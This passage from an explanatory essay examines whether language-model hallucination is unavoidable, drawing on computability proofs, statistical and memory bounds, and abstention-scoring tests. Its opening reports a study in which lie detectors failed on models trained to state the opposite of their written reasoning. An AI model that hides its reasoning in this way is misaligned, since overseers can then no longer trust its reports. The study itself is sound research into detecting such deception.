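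The objection about belief has held up better. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors. When models were instructed to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But every detector based on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they had concluded in their written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

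Levinstein and Herrmann still don't rule out that models have beliefs. They reject the argument, made by Bender among others, that a system trained only to predict words can't be tracking the truth. Tracking the truth may help a system predict words, as it helps with many other goals, so they regard whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question. The steering experiments supply some of what their uncle example lacks by showing that models use the confidence signal, but they don't show that a model has a belief about Michael Jordan, because the signal is only about confidence.

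### Familiar and true are different things

The Karpathy error suggests that the internal signal mostly tracks familiarity. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12,293 factual prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model whose training text often mentions Obama near "Chicago" may complete this with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. The same association would produce a correct answer to a question about where he taught law.

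The researchers separated errors of this kind from plain guesses by blocking the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt. If the model's output changed by more than it did on average for correct answers, they counted the error as driven by an association with the name. The results for Llama-3-8B were very different for the two kinds of error:

| Result for Llama-3-8B | Errors driven by an association | Other errors |
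|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| AUROC of detection methods | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Refusals after training to refuse | 33% | 82% |

Errors driven by an association made up 16 per cent of all errors, but nearly 30 per cent of errors about popular subjects, which people presumably ask about more often. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether what it recalls is true.

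A probe may be picking up features of the question rather than the model's internal state. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with classifiers that were given only features of the question, such as its wording or subject. For Qwen3-1.7B, adding internal activity improved predictions of whether an answer would be right by at most about 3 percentage points, which is within the noise. All 147 of that model's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. The model refused none of the obscure older questions, though it got two thirds of them wrong.

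In Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, internal activity added 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of trivia questions, and most of that gain remained when Kazei tested a probe trained on one set of questions on another. Kazei notes that Meta's post-training for Llama 3 included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. One comparison between companies can't show that this training caused the difference. If it did, developers can strengthen a model's internal signal of what it knows, as well as teach the model to act on it.

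### What the signal implies about understanding

Lindsey and colleagues describe the known-name circuit as a sign of "primitive" metacognition, meaning a basic ability to assess one's own knowledge. Searle could accept every detail of the circuit and still say that the model understands nothing, since his Chinese room would also output "I don't know" wherever a native speaker would say it. A system can therefore have some basis for declining to answer whether or not it understands. How well this works in practice depends on how accurate the circuit's signal is and how well training connects that signal to the answer.

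People who understand a question can still mistake recognising a name for knowing the person's work, so a pessimist can't assume that genuine understanding would prevent errors like the one about Karpathy. In a 1989 experiment called "Becoming famous overnight", Larry Jacoby and colleagues had people read a list of names and told them that none was famous. People tested straight away were seldom misled. A day later, people were more likely to judge those names famous than other non-famous names they had never seen. They still understood the word "famous", but they had forgotten where they had read the names.

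## The proof that every computable model must err somewhere

The experiments so far concern particular models, but Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) offer a proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that covers any model a computer could run. Suzuki and colleagues note that Wikipedia and the press have treated such results as fundamental limits of language models.

Xu and colleagues replace the real world with a function f that gives exactly one correct answer to every possible question. The function is computable, so some program could work out each answer in a finite number of steps. A language model, in their setting, is another computable function, which takes in any text and always finishes with some text as its answer. It can learn from any number of questions paired with f's correct answers. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, however many of these examples it has learned from,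 its answer to at least one question still differs from f's.

This definition is much broader than the usual meaning of "hallucination", because the wrong answer need not be plausible or confident. Taken literally, the definition makes even "I don't know" a hallucination if f gives a different answer.

### The diagonal construction

The proof is a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of all the models in some class, such as those whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Xu and colleagues put every current model in that class. The same model after 10 training examples and after 11 counts as two entries. A second list contains every possible question, and a table records each model's answer to each question. With three models and three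 questions, it might look like this:

| | How many legs does a spider have? | What is 7 × 8? | How many provinces does Canada have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **8** | 56 | 10 |
| Model B | 8 | **54** | 10 |
| Model C | 6 | 56 | **13** |
| f, first construction | 9 | 55 | 14 |
| f, second construction | 9 | 57 | 14 |

The first construction takes the answers on the diagonal, in bold, and adds 1 to each. Model A answered 8 to the first question, so f's answer is 9. Model B answered 54 to the second, so f's answer is 55. In the real lists, which never end, the correct answer to question i is still model i's answer plus 1. Every model on the list therefore disagrees with f on at least one question. And f is computable, because a program can find the correct answer to question i by running model i on it and adding 1.

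Xu and colleagues also prove a stronger version, in which every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. For each question, f's answer now differs from those of every model listed so far. In the table, it is 1 more than the largest of them. For the second question, the models' answers are 56 and 54, so f's answer is 57. Model A is then wrong from the first question on, model B from the second and model C from the third. If the lists are endless, every model is wrong on all but a finite number of questions.

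This method needs a program that can list the models. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that no program can list all the computable functions that always finish with an answer, because the diagonal construction would produce another such function missing from the list. To cover every computable model, Xu and colleagues therefore use a separate f for each. Suzuki and colleagues prove that a single truth can make every computable model err on infinitely many inputs. No program can compute that truth, because such a program would be a model that never errs.

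### What the theorem leaves open

Model A's three answers are all true, and it counts as hallucinating only because f gives spiders nine legs. The theorem shows that for any such list of models there is a possible set of facts about which every model makes at least one error, but not that the actual facts are such a set. Xu and colleagues apply the result to real models by treating their formal world as part of the real one. But they choose f after listing the models, specifically to make each of them wrong. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, illustrates the problem with a tester who asks a model for 1 + 1. When the model answers 2, the tester insists the answer is 3. After retraining, the model answers 3, and the tester insists the answer is 4.

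A few real questions work like this tester. If someone asks "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" and accepts only "yes" or "no", both answers are false. In that limited sense, every model that must answer also errs somewhere in the real world, as does a person who understands the question perfectly.

The theorem also gives no error rate for ordinary questions, because all the errors it guarantees could be on questions nobody will ever ask.

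The proof uses only the fact that a model computes its answers, so it would also cover a machine that understood its questions. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human mathematicians' understanding is not computable. Most logicians reject his argument, but the limit would hold even if he were right, because for any answerer, computable or not, changing every one of its answers gives a possible truth that it gets wrong everywhere. The theorem therefore can't support the linking premise, because the limit is the same with or without understanding.

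The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a version of this argument in 1963, long before language models existed, against Rudolf Carnap's search for a universal method of learning from experience. In Sterkenburg's simplified form, a method is given a sequence of 0s and 1s and assigns probabilities to the next digit. An opponent always supplies a digit to which the method gave a probability of one half or less. If the method is computable, the sequence is computable too, yet the method never learns to predict it.

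Xu and colleagues also prove that if f belongs to a class of functions that a program can list, some model can learn f without error from a finite number of examples. The model can use the first function on the list that fits all the examples so far, because the examples eventually rule out every wrong function listed before f.

Tests that Xu and colleagues ran between December 2023 and May 2024 show that the theorem explains little about actual errors. They asked five models to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. All five failed at length 7, which has only 128 such strings. A few lines of code would produce that list, so the limits of computability can't explain the failure. All five also failed to return the fifth character of strings 256 characters long, a task that Xu and colleagues class as learnable. They suggest that the training data had gaps, or that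 the models fell short of what is theoretically possible.

"Hallucination is Inevitable" nevertheless claims as a direct corollary that language models cannot be used automatically for safety-critical decisions without aids such as knowledge bases or human control. This may be sensible advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. An aircraft's autopilot software is also computable, so there is some function it fails to match, but it only needs to match the function that flies the aircraft.

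### Infinitely many errors at a negligible rate

Suzuki and colleagues reply that developers can make hallucination arbitrarily rare. Their proof assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as users' questions, that every example has an acceptable answer, and that there are enough examples. To know in advance how many are enough, developers also need some idea of how long questions tend to be. The proof assumes nothing about grammar and doesn't require the truth to be computable.

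It relies on a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores the training questions with their answers. The program returns the stored answer if a user asks one of those questions and returns nothing otherwise. With enough examples, it will have stored nearly every question users are likely to ask.

The number of examples needed to make hallucination rare can be enormous. Suppose questions use only 26 letters and a space, and at most 1 in 200 is longer than 20 characters. Even "What does PGGB stand for?" is longer than that, at 25 characters. To guarantee a 99 per cent chance of a hallucination rate below 1 per cent, the proof requires about 1.7 × 10³⁴ examples. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case without further assumptions about language. Real language has patterns that reduce the need for data, but their theorem doesn't measure by how much.

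The proof also bears on the linking premise. Rote Memorizer resembles Searle's rulebook, and nobody would credit it with understanding. Yet if its examples are correct, it never produces a false statement, because it either repeats an acceptable answer or returns nothing. More data only increases the share of questions it answers. In principle, a system that understands nothing can therefore answer almost everything people ask without an error floor. A pessimist can fairly object that nobody could collect 10³⁴ examples, which is a limit on data rather than on understanding.

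*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) separates the number of errors from their rate in a different setting, where an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and must produce new strings that belong to it. For one collection of possible languages, no algorithm can keep the number of errors finite, but an algorithm can bring the error rate down to zero. For another, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below 100 per cent. Theorems of this kind can yield error rates, but the rates depend entirely on the collection of languages, which is formally defined in a way that ordinary conversation is not.

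### The best case for a practical limit

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that such theorems matter in practice. They combine the diagonal argument with problems that no program can solve and limits on storage and data. They conclude that developers can reduce hallucination in particular domains but can't eliminate it universally.

Their proof that every model makes infinitely many errors contains a slip. For question k it uses the model numbered k mod (k + 1), the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. This is always k, so each model comes up only once. Taking the models in the order 0, then 0 and 1, then 0, 1 and 2, and so on fixes the proof, because each model then comes up infinitely often. But even with this fix, the theorem doesn't justify their description of hallucination as "pervasive rather than exceptional", since infinitely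 many errors can have a negligible probability.

Mohsin and colleagues are right that a finite model can't store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts. They go on to claim that learning m unrelated yes-or-no facts takes at least on the order of

(m / ε²) × log(m / δ)

examples, where ε is the error rate developers will tolerate and δ is the chance of failure they will accept. For millions of facts, they say, this exceeds any feasible body of text. But a program that simply memorises can need far fewer. If every example is correct and every fact is equally likely to appear, m × ln(m / δ) examples are enough to include every fact, with a chance of failure no greater than δ. For 10 million facts and a 1 per cent chance of failure, that is about 207 million examples, after which the program makes no errors at all. Language models usually train on trillions of tokens. In reality some facts appear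 far less often than others, and many never appear, which is a better reason to expect errors. But it is a statistical reason, and it depends on the data.

Their most serious argument concerns the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. The correct answer for each program doesn't depend on the model being tested. Mohsin and colleagues show that any model that answers either "stops" or "runs forever" for every program must be wrong about infinitely many of them. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of corrections and so solve the halting problem. They point out that users ask related questions, such as whether a loop in their code will terminate.

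This limit applies to real questions, but it doesn't give an error rate for the loops people write, for many of which the answer is easy to determine. It also applies only to a model that can't answer "I don't know". Mohsin and colleagues object that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness", but a refusal leaves the user without an answer rather than giving them a false one.

Researchers disagree about whether retrieval avoids this result. Xu and colleagues say their general theorem doesn't apply when a model receives outside information about the ground-truth function f. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025), which builds on their work, calls retrieval an "absolute escape". Mohsin and colleagues say it can't eliminate hallucination universally. A model with a fixed database is still a computable function, so there is some possible f for which it gives a wrong answer. But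 if the database contains the answers to the questions people ask, the system can get those right.

### How much can a system answer without ever being wrong?

Xu and colleagues accept that a model never hallucinates if it never answers. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024) describes a class of problems on which consistent reasoning always leads to hallucination unless the AI can say "I don't know", and proves that a trustworthy AI with that ability exists. The important measure is therefore how many questions an error-free system can still answer.

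Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, studies this for systems that can answer "yes", answer "no" or abstain. A simple example shows the obstacle. Take all the computer programs that print either "yes" or "no" and then stop. A system F has to predict which word each of them will print, and may abstain on any other program. F always finishes. Now write a program P that runs F on P's own code and reacts to the result:

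- If F predicts "yes", P prints "no", and F is wrong.
- If F predicts "no", P prints "yes", and F is wrong.
- If F abstains, P prints "yes", and F has declined a question it was supposed to answer.

To avoid error, F must abstain on P, although the question about P has a definite answer. Imamura's own example comes from mathematics. For any consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic, no program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the rest.

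This limit doesn't apply to simpler theories. For example, a program can settle every statement of arithmetic that uses only addition. In the richer theories, a program can search through proofs until it finds one that settles the statement, but it will run forever on statements that have neither a proof nor a refutation.

A system can avoid these errors by abstaining, but it will always leave some questions unanswered. Imamura says the theorem doesn't estimate how often deployed models hallucinate. The theorem also doesn't show that people care about any of the unanswered questions. It applies to any computable system, so understanding the statements wouldn't let a system answer every question.

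In practice, a model that abstains to avoid errors also discards right answers, because its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) cite Xu and colleagues' proof as part of a "theoretical ceiling", but their figures concern this separation. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25 per cent and a confidence AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5 per cent meant discarding 52 per cent of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was about 28 per cent, and it fell below 5 per cent only at 0.95 or above, which is higher than any method they found achieves on questions that demand a lot of knowledge. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never separate truths from errors perfectly. However, the loss shrinks as the separation improves, and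 the diagonal argument sets no limit on that improvement for ordinary questions.

### The open-world argument

Bowen Xu thinks hallucination is inevitable for a reason unrelated to computability. He rejects the diagonal proof partly because real inputs have a limited length, so there are only finitely many, and a large enough training set could in theory include them all. This is correct but of little practical use, since an alphabet of 30 characters allows about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ strings of 100 characters.

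His own argument starts from the fact that a model's experience is limited. A model may contradict something in its training data, and developers can in principle correct such errors because the data is finite. But it may also generalise wrongly from past data to a new case. He argues that this second kind of error is inevitable in an "open world", where the future may differ from the past and nobody fixes the tasks in advance. In Bertrand Russell's example, a turkey fed at the same time every day expects this to continue, until the day the farmer kills it. Training a second model to catch the errors doesn't solve the problem, because the second model has to generalise too.

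This is a good objection to relying on Suzuki and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that future questions resemble the training examples. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean there is a minimum error rate. A turkey that lives for 300 days is wrong about being fed only once. Bowen Xu himself accepts that in restricted domains, more data and careful training can often make hallucinations negligible.

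He also argues that a machine can't avoid error by answering "I don't know" to everything new, since it would then be unable to work out 1 × 2 from rules it had already learned. That is true of a machine that never generalises, but a system could generalise where a rule has proved reliable, and decline to answer or look up current information where it hasn't.

The open-world argument also applies to people, and Bowen Xu calls hallucination a structural byproduct of intelligence itself. Understanding wouldn't remove the problem, since the turkey could have understood its daily routine perfectly and still known nothing about the farmer's plans.

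## The statistical bound on errors from pretraining

The diagonal argument guarantees errors but doesn't give their rate on the questions people ask. A statistical theorem about pretraining does, at least for facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala proved the first version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and published a more general one with two colleagues in *Nature* in April 2026.

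### Predicting text and generating it

Kalai and Vempala start by noting that a language model can either predict what people will write or generate text. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday because of the good reviews. People write such sentences, so a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well. But a program that makes up such sentences will nearly always be wrong, because most combinations of person, food, place and day never happened. A model that predicts text well has to give these sentences about as much probability as they have in real text, so it will generate them about as often as people write them.

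Kalai and Vempala call facts like what Wilkins had for lunch arbitrary, because nobody could work out the missing ones from the training text. They call facts that follow from a rule, such as 572 < 120,523, systematic. They find no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong.

Their proof makes several simplifying assumptions. The training text contains no falsehoods, and each document states at most one arbitrary fact. False statements of the relevant kind vastly outnumber true ones. In the simplest version, every statement missing from the training text is also equally likely to be true. Then, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

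hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents and the singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. If falsehoods outnumber facts by a million to one and n is a million, the last two terms come to less than 1 percentage point. The rate is then governed by the singletons and by miscalibration, which here means how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies of real text.

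### What singletons measure

The share of facts a model has seen only once is related to how often it is wrong about facts it has never seen. The connection is an estimate that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. It uses the share of examples seen once to estimate the "missing mass", the probability that the next example will be something new.

Suppose a text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday it gives only once. If one of the 1,000 statements is set aside at random, the chance that the remaining 999 don't give that person's birthday is exactly 20 per cent. The statement set aside is much like the next one somebody writes, so about 20 per cent of future birthday statements should concern people whose birthdays the text never gives.

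A model could memorise all 200 singletons, so they are not the facts it must get wrong. Their number indicates how much the text leaves out. Collecting more text may not help much, because in many kinds of data a roughly constant share of items appears only once, however large the sample grows. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which turns some repeated facts into singletons.

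### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They did so by relating the generation of text to a simpler task, classifying statements as valid or invalid. The argument works as follows:

1. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors.
2. Make up a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random.
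3. Use the language model as a classifier. If it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, label the text valid. Otherwise label it an error.
4. Measure the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong.

For any language model, whatever its design, the theorem is

generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The generative error rate is the probability that the model produces an error. The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, is a form of miscalibration. It concerns the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and is the absolute difference between their total probability under the model and under the training distribution.

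The factor of 2 comes from the two kinds of mistake the classifier can make. If it accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. If it rejects valid texts, the model has given each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they have at most |V|/|E|. But a calibrated model gives the low-probability texts as a group the same total probability as they have in the training distribution, so the part of that total not given to valid texts goes to errors.

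A small example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the birthdays of 1,000 people come up equally often, and the training text gives only 800 of them. A calibrated model assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to each of the 800 true statements in the text. It has no information about the other 200 birthdays, so for each of those people it spreads 1/1,000 evenly over 365 dates, giving each date 1/365,000. There are 364,000 possible false statements, so the threshold is 1/364,000, and every statement about the 200 people falls just below it. The classifier therefore rejects 200 true birthdays, which make up 10 per cent of the test, and gets everything else right.

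Here δ is zero, so by the theorem the error rate must be at least 20 per cent minus 1,000/364,000, or 19.7 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 20 per cent times 364/365, or 19.9 per cent.

### The birthday calculation

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound based on singletons. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and "I don't know" is always valid. The training data consist of N questions, each paired with either the correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, any model trained on these data has an error rate of at least

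sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. There is also an efficient algorithm that produces a calibrated model, with δ equal to zero, whose error rate is, with the same probability, at most

sr − sr/(M + 1) + 13/√N

where M is the largest number of wrong answers to any question.

A birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so m and M are both 364. Suppose the singleton rate is 20 per cent, the model is calibrated and N is 100 million. The natural logarithm of N is about 18.4, and √N is 10,000. The minimum error rate is then

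0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 = 0.180

and the algorithm's error rate is at most

0.2 − 0.0005 + 0.0013 = 0.201

With the same singleton rate, other amounts of data give:

| Training examples | Minimum error rate | Error rate the algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

Kalai and colleagues conclude from the example that pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. That is a good approximation for very large datasets, but with fewer than about 330,000 examples the formula does not guarantee any errors. The rate is also an average that weights each question by how often it occurs in the training data, so a model could always be right about Einstein's birthday but almost always wrong about people mentioned only in a single obituary.

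Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that shows why no one can prove a much higher minimum error rate. The program memorises every fact in the training text. To generate a statement, it either picks an unseen one at random, with probability equal to the singleton rate, or repeats one it has memorised. It is nearly calibrated, and its error rate is at most the singleton rate. Like Rote Memorizer, it understands nothing, but no calibrated learner could do much better on these facts.

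Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose people writing about an obscure person's birthday give the date 60 per cent of the time and say they don't know it the other 40 per cent. A calibrated model will also give a date about 60 per cent of the time. The writers who gave a date knew it, but the model has to make one up.

### Why the bound applies to pretraining

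Pretraining adjusts a model to give real text as much probability as possible, which pushes δ towards zero. We can see why by multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a number s, then rescaling all probabilities to total 1. As s moves away from 1, the training loss changes at a rate equal to these texts' share of the model's output minus their share of the training distribution. The size of that difference is δ. If δ isn't zero, a slight change in s would reduce the loss, so there is still an easy way to improve the model.

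The bound therefore holds for error-free data, and it doesn't depend on the transformer or on generating one word at a time. The 2025 preprint from the OpenAI team notes that people also produce language one word at a time. It attributes the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, whereas Bender's explanation starts from the model's lack of access to meaning.

Post-training can change the objective, and then δ need not be small. In the example of the 1,000 people, suppose the model states only the 800 birthdays it has learned. It makes no errors, but those statements make up all of its output and only 80 per cent of the training distribution, so δ is 0.2 and the bound falls below zero. The same happens if the model answers "I don't know" about the other 200 people although the training text always gives a date. This is why Kalai and colleagues say that aligned models, meaning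 models trained to behave as people want, should be poorly calibrated.

A model can be poorly calibrated in this sense and still estimate its own accuracy very well, because poor calibration here only means that it produces some texts more or less often than its training data would suggest. A large δ also doesn't guarantee a low error rate. If the model picked one date for each of the 200 people and always gave that date, δ would again be about 0.2, but its error rate would still be 19.9 per cent.

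Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn against taking their theorem to mean that hallucination is inevitable. The preprint gives a counterexample, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or work out 3 + 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk on the research with OpenAI, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination "all the way down to zero".

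Kalai and colleagues deny on these grounds that hallucination is an inherent deficiency of language models. Their argument shows that the theorem doesn't prove a permanent minimum error rate. It gives less reason to expect an error-free model to be useful, since the database program answers very few questions, and the theorem doesn't show how many a model could answer without errors after post-training.

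An experiment by Miao and Kearns (2025) supports the role of calibration. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, they trained simple word-pair models on facts about films and varied how often each fact appeared. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to 50 per cent. The hallucination rate could stay well below the singleton rate because the models' miscalibration also rose.

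They then made models miscalibrated on purpose. They trained T5-Small, a transformer, on invented biographies with a singleton rate of about 28 per cent, and near the end of training they repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40 per cent, although the repetition gave the model no new facts. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though without the repetition it would have kept improving slowly. In two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10 per cent. The method makes a model more likely to state facts it has learned well, but it doesn't teach the model to admit ignorance, and all the models tested are tiny by current standards.

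### The puzzle of invented references

The singleton bound doesn't explain invented books and articles, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Authors and publishers want people to notice their work, so a title usually appears in several places, such as a personal web page, a journal's site and other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate for publications should therefore be low. Kalai and Vempala conclude that it isn't statistically necessary for a model to invent titles.

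This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets a minimum error rate but allows other causes to add errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may be a poor way to represent such facts. A database of titles taken from the same training text would be more reliable than a neural network.

The 2025 preprint gives a clearer case of a poor model. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and reliably found one D.

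A poor representation does impose a strict floor on errors for some model designs. A trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the previous two. It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence. If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. More training data wouldn't help, but later models avoid the error by using more of the sentence.

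### A limit from memory

A model may also lose titles because it has limited room to store them. Guo and Li study this limit on its own in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (February 2026). They suppose that a model must distinguish a set of random facts from all other plausible claims. To remove the problem of unseen facts, they make a closed-world assumption, under which any claim the model did not learn as a fact counts as false. They also assume ideal training and perfect data, so the only restriction is how many bits of information about the facts the model can store.

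The model gives each claim a confidence x between 0 and 1. The penalty is −ln x for a true claim and −ln(1 − x) for a false one, so confident mistakes are costly. One might expect a model short of memory to forget some facts, or to give doubtful claims a middling confidence. Guo and Li prove that the best use of memory is different. The model gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives most false claims a confidence of zero, but it gives a share q of them exactly the same high confidence as the facts. When facts are a tiny fraction of plausible claims, a model with b bits of memory per fact has

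q = 1/2ᵇ

A door attendant who remembers only the last three digits of a guest's ticket number would behave the same way. The attendant always admits the guest but also admits one stranger in 1,000, and has no reason to be less sure about the stranger than about the guest. Three digits hold about 10 bits of information, and 10 bits would give an error rate of 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

Suppose 10,000 of the 10 trillion possible 13-digit numbers are valid identity numbers. With 10 bits of memory for each valid number, a model would confidently accept nearly 10 billion invalid ones. With 20 bits, it would accept about 10 million. A program could avoid all errors by storing a complete list, which would need only about 31 bits per number. The minimum error rate in this theorem therefore depends on memory. Guo and Li's statement that perfect accuracy requires infinite memory applies when the number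 of plausible claims grows without limit.

A system can also use its memory to accept fewer claims. If it only has to answer "true" or "false", the memory needed per fact is

(1 − f) log₂((1 − f)/q) + f log₂(f/(1 − q))

where f is the share of facts it rejects and q is the share of false claims it accepts. With 10 bits per fact and no rejected facts, q is 1 in 1,024. If the system may reject half the facts, the same memory allows a q of about 1 in 4 million. Losing half the right answers is a high price, but the reduction in false ones is enormous.

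Guo and Li stress that a confidence threshold added afterwards can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. It can't do even that for a model that has minimised the penalty described above, because the model gives some false claims the same confidence as the facts, and any threshold that excluded those claims would also exclude every fact. The model would have to use its memory differently from the start, and they suggest putting more weight on rejecting falsehoods during training.

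Their experiments fit the theory fairly well. They trained small transformers on 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and the models gave some false strings as much confidence as the true ones. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters (adjustable numerical settings). The training data was either 10,000 random identity numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. In the fine-tuning runs, the information reflected in the model's scores was within 14 to 22 per cent of the theoretical minimum for its error rates.

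Commercial models have far more parameters than this, but Guo and Li argue that only a small part of a model's capacity is available for any one family of random facts, such as book titles. Grammar and other regularities improve predictions across the whole training text, so a model learns them first. Guo and Li cite a 2025 experiment by Pan, Wang and Li with 400,000 invented profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, reached only about 40 per cent accuracy on people who appeared four times in training. A model with 7.2 million parameters wrote grammatically but gave wrong details for almost all of these people. They were not singletons, so the result could also explain invented references.

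The two theorems differ in what they assume and in what would lower the error rate:

| | Singleton bound | Memory bound |
|---|---|---|
| Source of error | Facts missing from the training data | Too little memory for the facts in it |
| Memory | Unlimited | Limited |
| Calibration to the training text | Needed for the full bound | Not assumed |
| Effect of saying "I don't know" | Can remove the errors, by making the model miscalibrated | Reduces the errors, at the cost of some right answers |
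| Effect of outside documents | Can supply missing facts | Removes the need to memorise them |

### Would a learner that understood escape?

Neither theorem mentions understanding, and a learner that had it would be no better at guessing strictly arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of the photographed pets. Kalai and Vempala therefore expect even an ideal, superintelligent model to hallucinate if its goal is predictive accuracy.

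Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show how much of this follows from the assumptions. They define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data. Suppose that at most 1 in 1,000 unseen statements is true, and that each is equally likely to be true. Then, with 95 per cent probability, at least 98 per cent of a model's innovation goes to false statements, whether or not the model is calibrated. In this setting, only a model that never goes beyond its training statements can avoid hallucination entirely.

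But under the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, understanding cannot help a model identify the true ones. Das and Srivastava note that the framework counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the distribution that produced the training text, regardless of what the statement means. They add that feedback on a model's outputs might reduce hallucination even if the model keeps producing new statements.

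Real facts are often less arbitrary than this. If Wilkins is allergic to fish, someone who understands what an allergy is can rule out the tuna sandwich. Kalai and Vempala similarly note that a model may hallucinate less about people who eat the same lunch every day if it learns the habit. Functional understanding could therefore lower the error rate by revealing patterns, and a model that finds the same patterns in text gets the same benefit.

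Understanding doesn't help with storing random facts either, because they have no pattern that would allow a shorter description. In Guo and Li's experiments, Qwen3.5-2B learned faster than a model trained from scratch, but its pretraining did not measurably improve the trade-off between memory and error. If understanding consists partly of grasping general regularities, it may even use memory that could have held individual facts. People also have limited memory for random facts, and they deal with this by writing things down.

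A pessimist's best reply is that although understanding doesn't supply missing facts, it lets a speaker recognize when to abstain. Kalai and Vempala point out that people readily write an inequality nobody has written before, such as 17 < 124,398, but don't make up book titles. They explain that people know the inequality can be worked out and the title can't, which is presumably how people avoid hallucinating.

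That may well be how people do it, but the theorems don't require it. Even a learner with full understanding would make up birthdays if it kept imitating the frequencies of its training text. The program with the database and the calculator doesn't make them up, because it answers only the questions on its list and the sums it can work out. Kalai and Vempala also think language models may be able to represent the difference between facts they can derive and facts they would have to look up.

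## Tests that give credit for "I don't know": SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

Even if a model can represent the difference between facts it knows and facts it would have to make up, developers still have to train it to decline to answer. Most well-known tests give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so declining lowers the model's score and developers have little reason to train it to do so.

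### When guessing pays

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). For a model that is 60 per cent likely to be right, the best choice depends on the penalty:

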